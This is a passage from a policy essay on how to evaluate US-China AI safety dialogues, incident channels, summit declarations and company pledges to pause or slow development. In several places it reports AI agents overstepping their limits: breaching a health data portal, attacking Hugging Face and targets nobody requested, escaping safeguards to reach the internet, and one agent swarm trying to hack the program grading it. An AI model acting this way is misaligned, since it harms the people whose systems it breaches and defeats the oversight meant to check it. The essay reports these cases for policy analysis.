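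Refusing to talk also carries risks. Without a channel, an accident like the imagined break-in at a Chinese hospital could be mistaken for an attack. Such breaches already happen. According to VOA, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. An evaluator whose baseline assumes that nothing bad happens without a dialogue is therefore too favourable to the sceptics.

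Even an incident channel can expose sensitive information, though. To warn Beijing about an escaped AI agent, Washington would have to admit that an American company had lost control of it. Washington could identify the affected systems without explaining how the agent got in, but the Chinese engineers trying to stop it would want to know that too. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

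### Why harm must count as a negative result

Guest and colleagues argue that organisers should ask whether a dialogue's likely benefits outweigh its possible harms, rather than cancel it just because harm is possible. To answer that question, an evaluator needs a scale with negative scores for dialogues that do harm.

Suppose a funder supports ten dialogues. Five reduce risk by 1 unit each, three change nothing, and two leak know-how that raises risk by 4 units each. The net risk reduction is 5 − 8 = −3 units, or an average of −0.3 per dialogue. If the evaluator records the two harmful dialogues as having "no measurable benefit" and scores them 0, the average becomes +0.5. The funder will then pay for more dialogues, although the first ten increased risk overall.

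Often nobody knows whether a leak occurred, but an evaluator can still estimate how likely one was. Take a single dialogue with a benefit of 1 unit and a possible leak that would do 4 units of harm:

| Chance of a leak | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 30% | 1.2 | −0.2 |

If informed people put the chance of a leak anywhere between 10% and 30%, the evaluator should report the whole range from +0.6 to −0.2. Scoring an unproven leak as zero would be a mistake, and would also hide the value of good organisation. In this example, vetting participants well enough to cut the chance of a leak from 30% to 10% is worth 0.8 units, almost as much as everything useful the dialogue does.

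## Do participants keep cooperating after they disagree?

Most of a dialogue's benefits take years to appear, so they depend on whether participants return after a disagreement. A break here means a public refusal to sign, a walkout, or a lapse in meetings. AI safety dialogues have had at least three breaks since 2023, none of them a walkout.

What participants do after a disagreement interrupts a dialogue is stronger evidence than what they do at its launch. By the launch, the host has usually softened the text until the important guests will accept it, and participants have not yet had to give up most of what the dialogue will require. After the interruption, they know what the others want and roughly what they would have to give up, and they have an excuse to leave. A government that returns anyway presumably expects to gain something from the dialogue.

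A government may keep attending meetings after a disagreement for reasons other than cooperation, so attendance can be weak evidence that it is serious. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a government is serious. If a serious government would attend the next meeting 95% of the time, and one that only wants to keep up appearances would attend 85% of the time, attendance should raise the estimate to about 53%, which is hardly worth reporting. Letting foreign experts test one of its companies' models would be stronger evidence. If a serious government would do this 60% of the time and the other kind 10% of the time, the estimate should rise from 50% to about 86%.

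Attendance takes too little effort to count as evidence of cooperation when the officials were already meeting about something else, or when staying away would embarrass a government more than sending a junior official would. It is also weak evidence when a government can use the meeting to find out what its rival is doing. Chow reported that some former US officials value talks with China partly for that reason, and they would presumably want to attend whether or not they expected to cooperate.

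### A model of when cooperation can last

Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries have promised to let outsiders test their most capable models before release, which slows both of them down. Every year each country decides whether to keep the promise. The payoffs below are the ones the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments around 1980. Country A's payoff comes first:

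| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the promise | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A breaks it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the game lasts a single year, each country does better by breaking the promise, whatever the other does, so both break it and each get 1 instead of 3. If the game continues, each can threaten to retaliate. The simplest threat is permanent retaliation, where a country keeps the promise until the other breaks it and then never keeps it again.

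Whether this threat works depends on how much the countries care about the future. Let w be the weight a country gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. Let T be the temptation to break the promise while the other side keeps it (5), R the reward when both keep it (3), and P the payoff when both break it (1). A country that always keeps the promise gets

R + wR + w²R + … = R ÷ (1 − w)

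A country that breaks it now gets T once and P every year after that:

T + wP + w²P + … = T + wP ÷ (1 − w)

Keeping the promise is at least as good if

w ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P) = (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

In a race to build powerful AI, the weight may be low even if both governments are patient, because one country might gain a decisive lead and end the game. That country would no longer need the other's cooperation, and the other could no longer punish it. Suppose each country discounts next year's payoff by 10% and there is a 30% chance each year that one of them gains such a lead. The weight is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is high enough for cooperation to hold. If the chance is 50%, the weight falls to 0.45, which is too low.

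| Yearly chance that the game ends | Weight on next year | Total from keeping the promise | Total from breaking it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 30.0 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 8.1 | 6.7 |
| About 44% | 0.50 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

This supports part of the security sceptics' case. If McGuire is right that Beijing believes it can catch up, and Washington believes it can gain a permanent lead, both may expect the game to end soon, which would give neither much reason to keep a burdensome promise.

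Even with a 50% yearly chance that the game ends, cooperation could hold again in the model if the two countries could check on each other every six months instead of every year. The weight on the next round would then be about 0.67 (the square root of 0.45), and halving the payoffs for the shorter round does not change the threshold. More frequent dialogue meetings only help in this way if they reveal what each side has done.

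Retaliation doesn't have to be permanent to deter a country from breaking the promise. A country that breaks it gains 2 points this year and loses 2 points in every year of retaliation. Suppose each year's points count 0.63 times as much as the previous year's. One year of retaliation then takes away the equivalent of about 1.3 points today, which is too little to deter the country, but two years take away about 2.05, which is just enough. A temporary suspension of cooperation can therefore help sustain cooperation, so an evaluator shouldn't count every break as a failure.

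The model has serious limits. It shows when cooperation can hold, but if each country expects the other to cheat, cheating is the best response at any weight. It assumes that each country can see what the other did, which is rarely true of AI testing, and that whoever made a threat will still be in office to carry it out. It also treats the end of the game as worth nothing to either side, although the winner might gain enormously. If cheating makes a country more likely to win, the temptation is larger. With a T of 9, for instance, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The model also has only two players, whereas in a summit series with dozens of governments, each may leave it to the others to punish a cheat.

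These numbers can help an evaluator decide what to look for after a break, but nobody should use them to forecast whether the United States and China will cooperate.

### Five questions about a break

- Who returned? The participants that can affect the risk matter more than the total number.
- How soon did they return? An evaluator can compare the gap with how often they met before and with how fast AI changed in the meantime.
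- At what rank? A minister can usually promise more than a junior official can, though a minister may have come mainly for another purpose.
- On the same subject? If participants resume by dropping the subject they quarrelled about, contact has survived but cooperation on that subject has not.
- What new cost did they accept? This could be money, a delayed product, a disclosure or criticism at home, as long as they were not already bearing it before the break.

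The last question matters most because a government that only wants to look cooperative can do well on the other four without giving up much.

### The AI summits

China signed the declaration at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Six months later in Seoul, it took part in the ministers' session but did not sign their statement, although 27 other countries and the European Union did. The break was only partial, since the Chinese company Zhipu signed the companies' commitments at the same summit. China sent a vice premier to the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and signed the final statement.

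In Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit's declaration, for different reasons. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

Both countries endorsed the next summit's text, the New Delhi declaration, a year later in February 2026. More than 80 governments supported it, including China's, after the Indian government delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures. The declaration relied on voluntary initiatives and contained no binding commitments. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, had told the summit a day earlier that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, so its signature can't have meant much change in policy.

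| Question | China after Seoul | United States after Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Who returned? | China | The United States, and also the United Kingdom |
| How soon? | At the next summit, nine months later | At the next summit, a year later |
| At what rank? | A vice premier | A White House science adviser, after a vice president in Paris |
| On the same subject? | Partly; the French hosts had added work and culture | Partly; the Indian hosts stressed development and access |
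| What new cost? | None that outsiders can see | None that outsiders can see |

The summit series does well on the first two questions. None of these three governments has left the series over its refusal to sign, and each came back at the first opportunity. This has some value because a host who expected a refusal to end the series would have to give every important participant a veto over the text.

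But both the governments and the texts changed between summits, so it is hard to tell whether Washington became more willing to cooperate or India wrote something that Washington had no reason to refuse. The British case points towards the second explanation. If London really thought the Paris text was too weak on national security, a declaration built on voluntary initiatives probably didn't satisfy it, yet London endorsed it. A fairer test of whether cooperation survived would be whether all three governments sign a summit text as demanding on severe risks as the Seoul statement.

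The Paris meeting of November 2026 was closer to such a test because its declaration was about safety. The US Treasury secretary took part, but his government was not among the first to sign. So the US government seems willing to keep attending and to sign declarations that require little of it, which could continue for years without reducing any risk.

### Official talks between the United States and China

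These talks are bilateral, but they are a harder test of cooperation than the summits because the two governments have more to fear from each other and have kept quarrelling throughout.

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | No joint statement and no second round |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima | An understanding on nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | Agreement to start a government dialogue on AI |
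| September 2026 | Trade negotiators meet in New York | First AI dialogue under the trade talks |
| Late September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington | Agreement on regular exchanges and an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | No published details about the channel |
| 27 November 2026 | Reported date of the next AI round | Unknown |

The Geneva meeting followed an agreement between Biden and Xi in California six months earlier. The Americans came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and the head of a foreign ministry department led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The talks lapsed, though neither side announced an end to them. Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia* says it was unclear whether more talks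 would follow the two presidents' understanding on nuclear weapons in Lima. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* describes little further cooperation until May 2026.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that month to launch a dialogue between their governments, even though the White House had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology and China had blocked Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents. Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol, in particular to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that discussing difficult subjects such as chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere.

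Four months later there was still no dialogue. *陸學者：美欲AI對話 拖延中國發展*, an article from the Taiwanese news group UDN, reports what Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, told a security forum in Beijing the week before Xi's visit to Washington. Wu suspected that the United States was proposing AI talks as another way of slowing China down, though he also wanted the two countries to discuss the risks and consider drawing up rules. His suspicion is nearly the opposite of McGuire's view that China wants safety talks in order to catch up. At most one of them can be right about which country gains from the talks at the other's expense.

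The dialogue then began within days. China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of trade talks, led by Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Calling it the first left out the earlier talks in Geneva. At the Washington summit that followed, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next meeting to be held by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

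The Geneva and New York meetings were about 28 months apart. At the pace the UN panel estimates, the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle would have doubled four to seven times in that period. Officials familiar with the systems of May 2024 would have had to start again, and most of the American officials had changed after the election anyway. The unofficial dialogue between Brookings and CISS kept meeting throughout, which supports the case for such channels.

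The participants' rank rose from department heads to a vice premier, He Lifeng, and a Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. But the two were already meeting to discuss tariffs, and neither government has published how much of their time they spent on AI. A separate meeting between less senior people with technical expertise might have been a stronger sign of interest.

It is harder to say whether putting AI under the trade talks makes the dialogue more durable. Both governments want a trade deal, so neither will lightly walk out of a meeting that covers both AI and tariffs. But if the trade talks collapse, the AI dialogue may end too. The two sides also seem to have protected the dialogue by keeping their worst dispute, over chip export controls, out of it. According to *中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said those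 controls were not on the agenda.

There is some evidence that the new dialogue can survive disagreement. Huxiu also reports that on 8 September American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, or training their own models on the answers of American ones. Chinese officials rejected the charge but still came to New York. The US tightened its chip rules again on 16 November, and Xi met Trump three days later. In 2024, similar complaints seem to have filled the only meeting.

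The US and Chinese governments disagreed on what to call the subject. The White House announced that both sides would use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and went on using "artificial intelligence". This did no visible harm, but the two governments could also leave a meeting with different accounts of how they had defined "serious incident", which would matter much more.

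The fifth question is about new burdens, and very few are known. Each government has put up with criticism from its own hawks, a real burden that neither has measured. Neither is known to have delayed a model, shared data on an incident or changed a law because of the talks.

### Did the November round take place?

Expectations for November were modest. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit", and other experts thought a first exchange of information about recent incidents and safety practices would show that both governments were serious. Bessent was a little more ambitious. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before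 release.

The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November apparently did not count as the next round of the dialogue. Five days later, a caption on Gilad Abiri's column in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still described the next dialogue as due in November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November and said that both sides had confirmed it and were preparing the agenda and participant list under the trade talks.

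As of early December, no news outlet appears to have reported that this round took place or what it produced. Officials may have held it quietly, postponed it or cancelled it.

The days before the AI round were tense. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. The next day, China's commerce ministry asked the United States to return to "dialogue and consultations" and reserved the right to take countermeasures, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). If the AI round depended on the trade negotiators, the tariff gave them a more urgent issue to discuss.

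The week without news about AI is suggestive but proves little, because such a delay is not unusual. The commerce ministry announced the first meeting of a working group on farm trade, held in Beijing, the day after it ended, as Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade* shows. But when the Board of Trade itself met by video on 13 November, the ministry did not announce it until 19 November, according to The Straits Times.

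Broader contact between the US and China also continued. US and Chinese military officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Trump and Xi were still expected to meet again in December, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

An evaluator should record the result of the November round as unknown, because an announced date does not make it a success. If the two governments did not meet in November, whether they missed their deadline depends on which account one uses. The White House promised an exchange by November, while UDN reports that they agreed on the fourth quarter, which would allow a meeting in December. A delay of a few weeks would matter much less than another lapse like the one after Geneva.

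### How far the incident channel exists

The incident channel is the two governments' most concrete agreement, and it could be useful even if the rest of the dialogue failed. Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its own country's AI models is involved in a serious incident. Neither government has said publicly who would answer an alert or what would happen next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the September announcement also gave no start date for the channel.

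| Part of the channel | What the governments have announced | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Serious incidents" | Which events count, and who decides |
| Staff | Nothing | Which agency answers at each end, and at what hours |
| Content of a warning | Nothing | Whether it names the company, the model or the systems affected |
| Duties after a warning | Nothing | Whether the other side must reply, investigate or hold back from retaliating |
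| Start | Nothing | When the first message could go through |

Experts disagree about what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thought anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. The channel might carry messages every month under Triolo's threshold but go unused for years under Chan's. More frequent use would give both sides more practice, though officials who receive many minor warnings may start to ignore them.

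The threshold is also a political problem. Huxiu says the main disagreement is over who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, and Beijing does not want Washington to decide this alone. If each side decides for itself, each can keep quiet about the incidents that embarrass it most.

A near miss from the spring of 2026 shows why these details matter. According to Huxiu's account of a CNN report based on four sources, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces were ready to board the ship when a senior analyst realised that the claim was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. If the account is right, this may be the most dangerous AI incident yet between the two countries. The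 planned channel probably would not have covered it, however, because no model had escaped and nobody had hacked anything. The Americans who believed the report had no reason to send a warning, and those who realised it was wrong stopped the operation themselves. The channel might have helped only if the Americans had boarded the ship and then needed to explain why.

A channel like this also requires domestic preparation. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. Washington can't warn Beijing about an agent that has escaped from an American company if the company hasn't told Washington. Each government would then need technical staff who can judge within hours whether a report is credible. Each could begin both tasks now without the other's consent, and an evaluator could check whether it has.

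The duties that follow a warning have received the least attention. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks a hotline could be a step in the right direction, but he finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not under attack if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. A phone call alone would not be enough, because a government that really was attacking would make the same call. The warning would be more convincing if the sender also gave the receiver something it would be reluctant to give up, such as the agent's logs, the means to shut it down, or permission for the receiver's engineers to question the company behind the agent.

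In the comparable military talks, the two armed forces have discussed unsafe encounters at sea and in the air for many years, and they agree fairly well on what counts as a collision. Even so, progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow amid differing views within the US administration, according to a report cited by The Korea Times. An AI incident channel that is still vague two months after its announcement is therefore not a sign of bad faith, though the vagueness would be harder to excuse after a year.

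### What durable cooperation would look like

The next test will come on 10 January 2027, when the trade truce between the two countries is due to end. If they extend it, further AI meetings in the first half of the year will be only weak evidence that both governments value the talks for their own sake, since the officials will be meeting anyway. If the truce collapses and the AI talks continue, with the same people or new ones of similar rank, that would be the best evidence so far. In the terms of the prisoner's dilemma, the two governments would be cooperating on AI despite having good reasons to retaliate against each other.

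A second test is whether a government uses the channel to warn its rival about an accident at one of its own leading companies before journalists find out. Such a warning would hurt the government's prestige and perhaps give away some intelligence, whereas it loses nothing by reporting somebody else's failure. One such warning would be stronger evidence of cooperation than ten rounds of talks, particularly if it came in the weeks after a new tariff or sanction. The receiver's response would be just as informative. If it used the warning to criticize the sender in public, the sender would probably not send another.

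Real incidents of this kind may be rare, so evaluators should also look for preparation that takes effort. Within a year of the September summit, each government could name the office that answers the channel, require its companies to report serious incidents to that office, and exchange a test message with the other government at an unannounced hour. Both could publish the dates of these tests without revealing anything sensitive. If none of this has happened by September 2027, but the leaders have met several more times and praised the dialogue at each meeting, an evaluator should conclude that the governments are still talking but have not yet begun to cooperate.

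A change of government would test the dialogue more severely. The 2024 talks did not continue after Trump succeeded Biden, and the 2026 talks depend heavily on Trump and Xi, who like to stress how well they get on. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they were "never going to have a problem" while both of them stayed in power, according to The Straits Times. He meant this as reassurance, but it also describes the risk that relations will worsen once either man leaves office. If officials below the two leaders have their own meeting schedule, contacts and written duties by January 2029, the dialogue will end only if the next president decides to end it. Without those arrangements, it could lapse again by default.

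## How agreed limits are adopted, reinterpreted or dropped

Governments can keep meeting for years without giving anything up, so an evaluator also has to follow what becomes of the limits they announce. An agreed limit is a statement by participants of something they will not do or a level of risk they will not exceed. A red line is an agreed limit meant to hold without exception. Many limits stall before they change what anyone does, and it helps to ask which of six stages a limit has reached:

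| Stage | What has happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Somebody has put the limit into words | A dated text with named authors |
| Endorsed | Those it would bind have accepted it | Signatures, or matching accounts from each side |
| Defined | They agree which cases cross the line | Thresholds or examples that two outsiders would apply in the same way |
| Written into rules | A law, military order or company policy contains it | The text, and the name of whoever applies it |
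| Verified | Somebody else checks conduct | Reports by inspectors with real access |
| Obeyed at a cost | A participant has given up something it wanted | A cancelled release or operation, and records showing why |

Limits don't always pass through the stages in this order. Companies adopt policies with limits that no dialogue proposed, and governments sometimes endorse a limit because nobody has defined it yet. Compliance, the last stage, is the easiest to misjudge, because participants also keep promises that require little change in their behavior. An evaluator has to show that the participant had a reason to exceed the limit and didn't.

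### The scientists' red lines

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing signed a statement with five red lines. They wanted no AI system to:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
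- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

No government or company appears to have adopted this wording, though many have written about the same dangers. The safety frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit often cover biological weapons, and Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, describe Chinese government frameworks that address loss of control. These similarities are poor evidence that the scientists influenced policy, because the concerns were common before they met. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category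 of risk except privacy. They collected the documents in April 2024, within weeks of the Beijing meeting, so the scientists can hardly have caused the overlap.

The red lines are also only partly defined, as an incident in July 2026 shows. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program grading them, though the economic damage was minimal (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Two signatories could disagree in good faith about whether the agents crossed the line on cyberattacks. The agents probably did not cross it if the line is about harm done. But the scientists wrote about what a system is *able* to do, and agents that can break into one company might be able to do serious financial damage elsewhere.

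The line on self-improvement has a different gap. Amodei writes that AI systems across the industry have begun to help build the next generation of AI. This does not cross the line as long as a person approves each step, even if that person approves everything without scrutiny.

On the scale, the red lines have been proposed and partly defined. The scientists who endorsed them would not be the ones holding back a product or a weapon. This is a fair result for an unofficial meeting, which can't bind anyone, but it becomes less impressive each year that no government takes up the list.

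### Human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting, so outsiders don't have to rely on one side's account. The limit is also fairly precise, because decisions to use nuclear weapons are rare and everyone knows roughly who makes them.

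It had little depth, however. The United States had already promised in a 2022 review of its nuclear policy to keep a human in the loop, and neither government is known to have wanted a machine to decide to use nuclear weapons. The limit also does not cover the evidence a president relies on. If an AI system reports that incoming missiles will land in twelve minutes, a president who orders a counterattack is in control in the sense the two leaders agreed, but may have no time to find out whether the system is wrong.

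This limit has therefore reached the second stage, most of the third and, on the American side, the fourth. No outsider verifies that the governments follow it, and no one knows whether either has ever given up anything it wanted in order to do so.

### Human control of major military operations

Donald Trump and Xi discussed a much broader limit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The American account comes mainly from the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who described the limit in two ways in one interview. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and also that "no major military operation" should begin without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first would cover a drone's choice of which truck to hit, while the second might cover only the decision to start the campaign.

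| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave it | Bessent and Trump, in television interviews | The foreign ministry and the state news agency |
| What humans should control | Military decisions, or major military operations | AI in general |
| Limits on military systems | Humans must be involved | None mentioned |
| Joint written text | None | None |

The Czech site Centrum.cz noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting did not mention specific limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

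The best evidence of how far the two leaders got comes from Trump, who told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have some limits, at least minimal ones. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's report for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

At least six things remain undefined. The technology site TechRadar and Centrum.cz raise some of them, and the others follow from the wording:

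- which operations count as major
- whether cyberattacks count as military operations
- whether a human must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole
- how much time and information that person needs
- whether the limit covers AI that recommends targets but does not fire
- who would check compliance, and how

The third and fourth items could determine whether the limit has any effect. Suppose an AI system proposes 200 targets in an hour and an officer has to approve each one. A human is involved in every decision, but with only 18 seconds per target, she will probably approve almost everything the system suggests. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to act faster than its adversaries, and that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

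An evaluator should place this limit between the first and second stages, because only one side has publicly endorsed it in the form that would constrain its armed forces. The next evidence to look for is an order from the Pentagon or the Chinese military that mentions the understanding or changes who has to approve what. A 2023 Pentagon directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, so an order that only repeated those words would be weak evidence.

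Trump's other remarks on the trip make a written agreement look unlikely. He rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi, according to the Euronews headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Yet Mint, citing Fox News, reported that he said both leaders wanted regulations. These positions can both hold, because two governments can limit their own armies without regulating anyone else. But they give very little guidance to officials who have to turn the conversation into rules.

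### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Companies can define and adopt limits much faster than governments can, and they can also drop them faster. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

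Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and it loses its influence over how the others build AI. Amodei still holds a version of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

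The argument has some force, because a pause by one company could increase the overall risk if it only moves customers and researchers to a rival with weaker safeguards. Critics reply that the company is part of the race it describes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic induces others to race by racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, and he considers the example inadequate. The new policy also allows the company to continue when it would lose a lot by stopping, which is when a promise to stop matters most.

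The form of the new condition is also a problem. At most one company can have a significant lead at any time, so if every developer adopted the condition, at most one would have to pause, and in a close race none would. A promise to pause if rivals also pause would be more useful to a dialogue than one that depends on being ahead, because organisers could collect matching promises from several companies until all of them took effect together.

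The bracketed sentence in Amodei's essay is a much weaker limit than the old pledge. The pledge depended on whether safeguards were adequate for a given model, which outsiders could at least argue about. The new sentence depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe about AI in general, and they could believe that safe AI is possible while releasing a model that isn't safe.

The original pledge had reached the fourth stage. Anthropic withdrew it before any model was publicly known to have triggered it, so nobody learned whether the company would have kept it when that required a large sacrifice.

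### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI did hold back a model. It shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September 2026. That month the company also paused the training and evaluation of most of its more capable models, after one of them bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

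Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, later wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*). Outsiders can't check how much OpenAI lost, though a company that postpones its best product in a fast-moving market surely loses something. The delay was temporary, and by early December a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the market (Mowshowitz, *AI #197*).

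OpenAI's September pause is the clearest case here of a developer restraining itself to its own disadvantage, but little of the credit belongs to any dialogue. The Seoul commitments include a promise not to deploy models whose risks stay too high, but OpenAI had published its own safety framework in 2023, before Seoul, and the immediate cause of the pause was a model that had escaped its restrictions. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to act, because a model that ignores its instructions is dangerous to customers. A harder test of restraint would be a model that served its customers well and endangered only other people.

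The Seoul text might have had an indirect effect, for instance by helping OpenAI's safety staff win an internal argument. Without evidence of such an effect, the baseline assumption is that OpenAI would have held the model back even without the dialogue.

### The proposal to slow down

Amodei's September essay proposed that all developers adopt what had been one company's choice. He wanted them to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that a swarm as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

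His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies and governments in democracies would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step.

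On 30 November Amodei published a more detailed version in the form of principles for a law, together with a list of what Anthropic would do without one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises both. The gap between them is wide:

| | The law he proposes | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a much more capable model helps improve its successors | About 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend | 14 days, as an experiment |
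| Power to stop training or release | A public authority, under clear procedures | Anthropic itself |
| Outside evaluators | Every leading developer must admit them | Anthropic has begun working with them |

Anthropic also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its safeguards were not good enough by then. Smaller internal research projects continue. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, which slows its progress on capabilities if these people would otherwise have worked on making its models more capable.

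Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long warned about AI, compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near a cliff. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that Amodei's 14 days amount to slowing down to 85. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Anthropic's model Claude would reach the level of capability he fears.

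On that assumption, Anthropic's experiment would add at most 84 days (6 × 14), or 12 weeks, and Amodei's proposed law would add at most 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months. These are upper limits because researchers could use older systems to keep improving models during the wait. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His proposed law would come close to that, but the experiment falls far short. He does call the experiment a small first step, but an evaluator should score what the company does now and record the rest as a proposal.

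On the same day, Altman and Brockman instead proposed "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", with new safeguards in place before systems cross each successive threshold. They also called for common standards, so that a company that takes more time over safety does not lose out to faster rivals. They did not say who would enforce any of this. It is also unclear how to measure capability relative to people. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is convenient for comparing models, but a threshold based on it would still require an estimate of how much harder models become to control as their predictions improve.

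Neither company has stopped releasing new models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the month it listed its shares on the stock market, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. This is consistent with Amodei's proposal, as he had said he did not mean a halt. Without a halt, the proposal is hard to test because outsiders can't see how many models a company would otherwise have released.

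### The objections in Hong Kong

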